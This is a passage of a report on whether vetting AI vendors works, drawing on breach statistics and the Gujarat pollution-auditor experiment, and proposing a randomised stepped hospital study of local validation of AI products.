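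Surveys of buyers are harder to interpret. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) found that organisations that had suffered a breach gave vendor assessments a higher priority than other organisations did. The paper takes this as a sign that the assessments may help to prevent breaches, but the breaches may instead have led these organisations to prioritise assessments. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships in this field can be spurious.

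The evidence is better on what vendors should do themselves. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of security measures and found that installing fixes quickly and managing which systems attackers can reach consistently performed best. A buyer with time for only a few security questions should probably ask about these two measures.

Verizon reports that third parties were involved in 48 per cent of more than 22,000 breaches, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. The measure includes breaches involving flaws in vendors' software as well as attacks on vendors, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). It doesn't show whether the victims had vetted those vendors.

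The share was 34 per cent in finance, where supervisors expect vetting, and 61 per cent in manufacturing. Vetting might explain the difference, but Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes also affect comparisons between industries. All of these figures concern security, not the accuracy of vendors' AI.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

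- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the results. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but the independent engineers found that 59 per cent were above it.

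Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The changes cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limit, so accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish it.

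The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They also tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which ones were necessary. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

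### What carries over to AI vendors

AI vendors also usually choose and pay their auditors, so the Gujarat changes could work fairly well for security audits. A group of insurers could collect a fixed fee from each vendor, assign auditors at random and pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests.

Accountants already review one another's work, but mostly by examining the auditor's files. In Gujarat, the engineers returned to the same plant and repeated the measurement, usually within a couple of weeks.

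An AI product's accuracy is harder to audit this way than a chimney's emissions, which two teams can measure and compare with a legal limit. The product's error rate can differ for each buyer, and usually no law sets an acceptable rate. The vendor may also update the model before the second team tests it. The auditors would need to test a fixed version on a shared set of cases, and each buyer would still need to validate the product locally.

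AI vendors also rarely face a penalty as severe as having their electricity cut off. Usually the main threat is that customers will refuse to buy, which works only if enough of them read the audit and can switch to another product. Without that threat, better audits might lead to honest reports without improving the products.

### Shifting blame or deterring weak vendors

According to an ISACA article, most organisations' vendor-risk programmes exist to document compliance and were never meant to prevent breaches. A completed questionnaire protects the manager who bought the product, who can show after a failure that the vendor gave the right answers. Testing the product is riskier for the manager, who would have to act on or explain any fault it revealed. A manager who mainly wants to avoid blame may therefore prefer not to test the product thoroughly.

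Vetting may deter weak vendors before they bid. A vendor that expects to fail may improve its product or not apply, and neither would appear in the buyer's record of rejections. The Gujarat results partly support this, because the most polluting plants apparently cut their pollution once they expected auditors to report accurately.

A check deters weak vendors only if it is harder for them to pass than for good vendors. Any vendor can answer "yes" on a questionnaire, and Delve's customers could allegedly get a clean audit report without doing the work. Local validation is harder to fake if the buyer keeps the correct answers secret. Questionnaires without supporting documents therefore probably do more to shift blame than to prevent harm, while a test with a pass mark announced in advance has a better chance of keeping weak products out.

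A buyer could check whether such a test deters vendors by announcing it and recording which ones withdraw. If those vendors' products later do badly with other customers, the test probably kept out vendors the buyer should have avoided. The test is also excluding vendors it shouldn't if good small ones withdraw because they can't afford to take part.

### A study that could settle the question

Hospitals could provide much better evidence by adopting local validation in stages. Suppose 40 hospitals agree to require it for AI that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. Researchers put the hospitals in random order. No hospital validates in the first quarter, and eight hospitals start in each quarter after that. Each hospital buys and updates AI as usual until its turn.

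The random order prevents the most careful hospitals from all starting first. By comparing hospitals within the same quarter, the researchers can also avoid crediting validation with improvements that come from better models. They would record:

- the faults that each hospital finds in a product;
- whether the hospital then rejects the product, limits its use or gets a fault fixed, compared with the plan it wrote down beforehand;
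- the number of patients who suffer serious harm that a timely warning could have prevented.

The count of harmed patients should include patients at hospitals that rejected or delayed a product. Otherwise, validation could look safe even if it kept useful AI away from patients.

If 1 per cent of patients suffered such harm and validation reduced this to 0.8 per cent, the study would need about 35,000 patients with validation and 35,000 without. In practice it would need more, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Reading 70,000 files at ten minutes each would take nearly 12,000 hours. The researchers could instead use hospital records to find cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care. Clinicians who did not know whether the hospital had started validation would then judge only those cases.

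If one hospital finds a fault, the vendor may fix it for every customer. Hospitals that are still waiting would then benefit too, and the study would underestimate the effect of validation. The researchers should therefore record which version each hospital uses and when each fix arrives.
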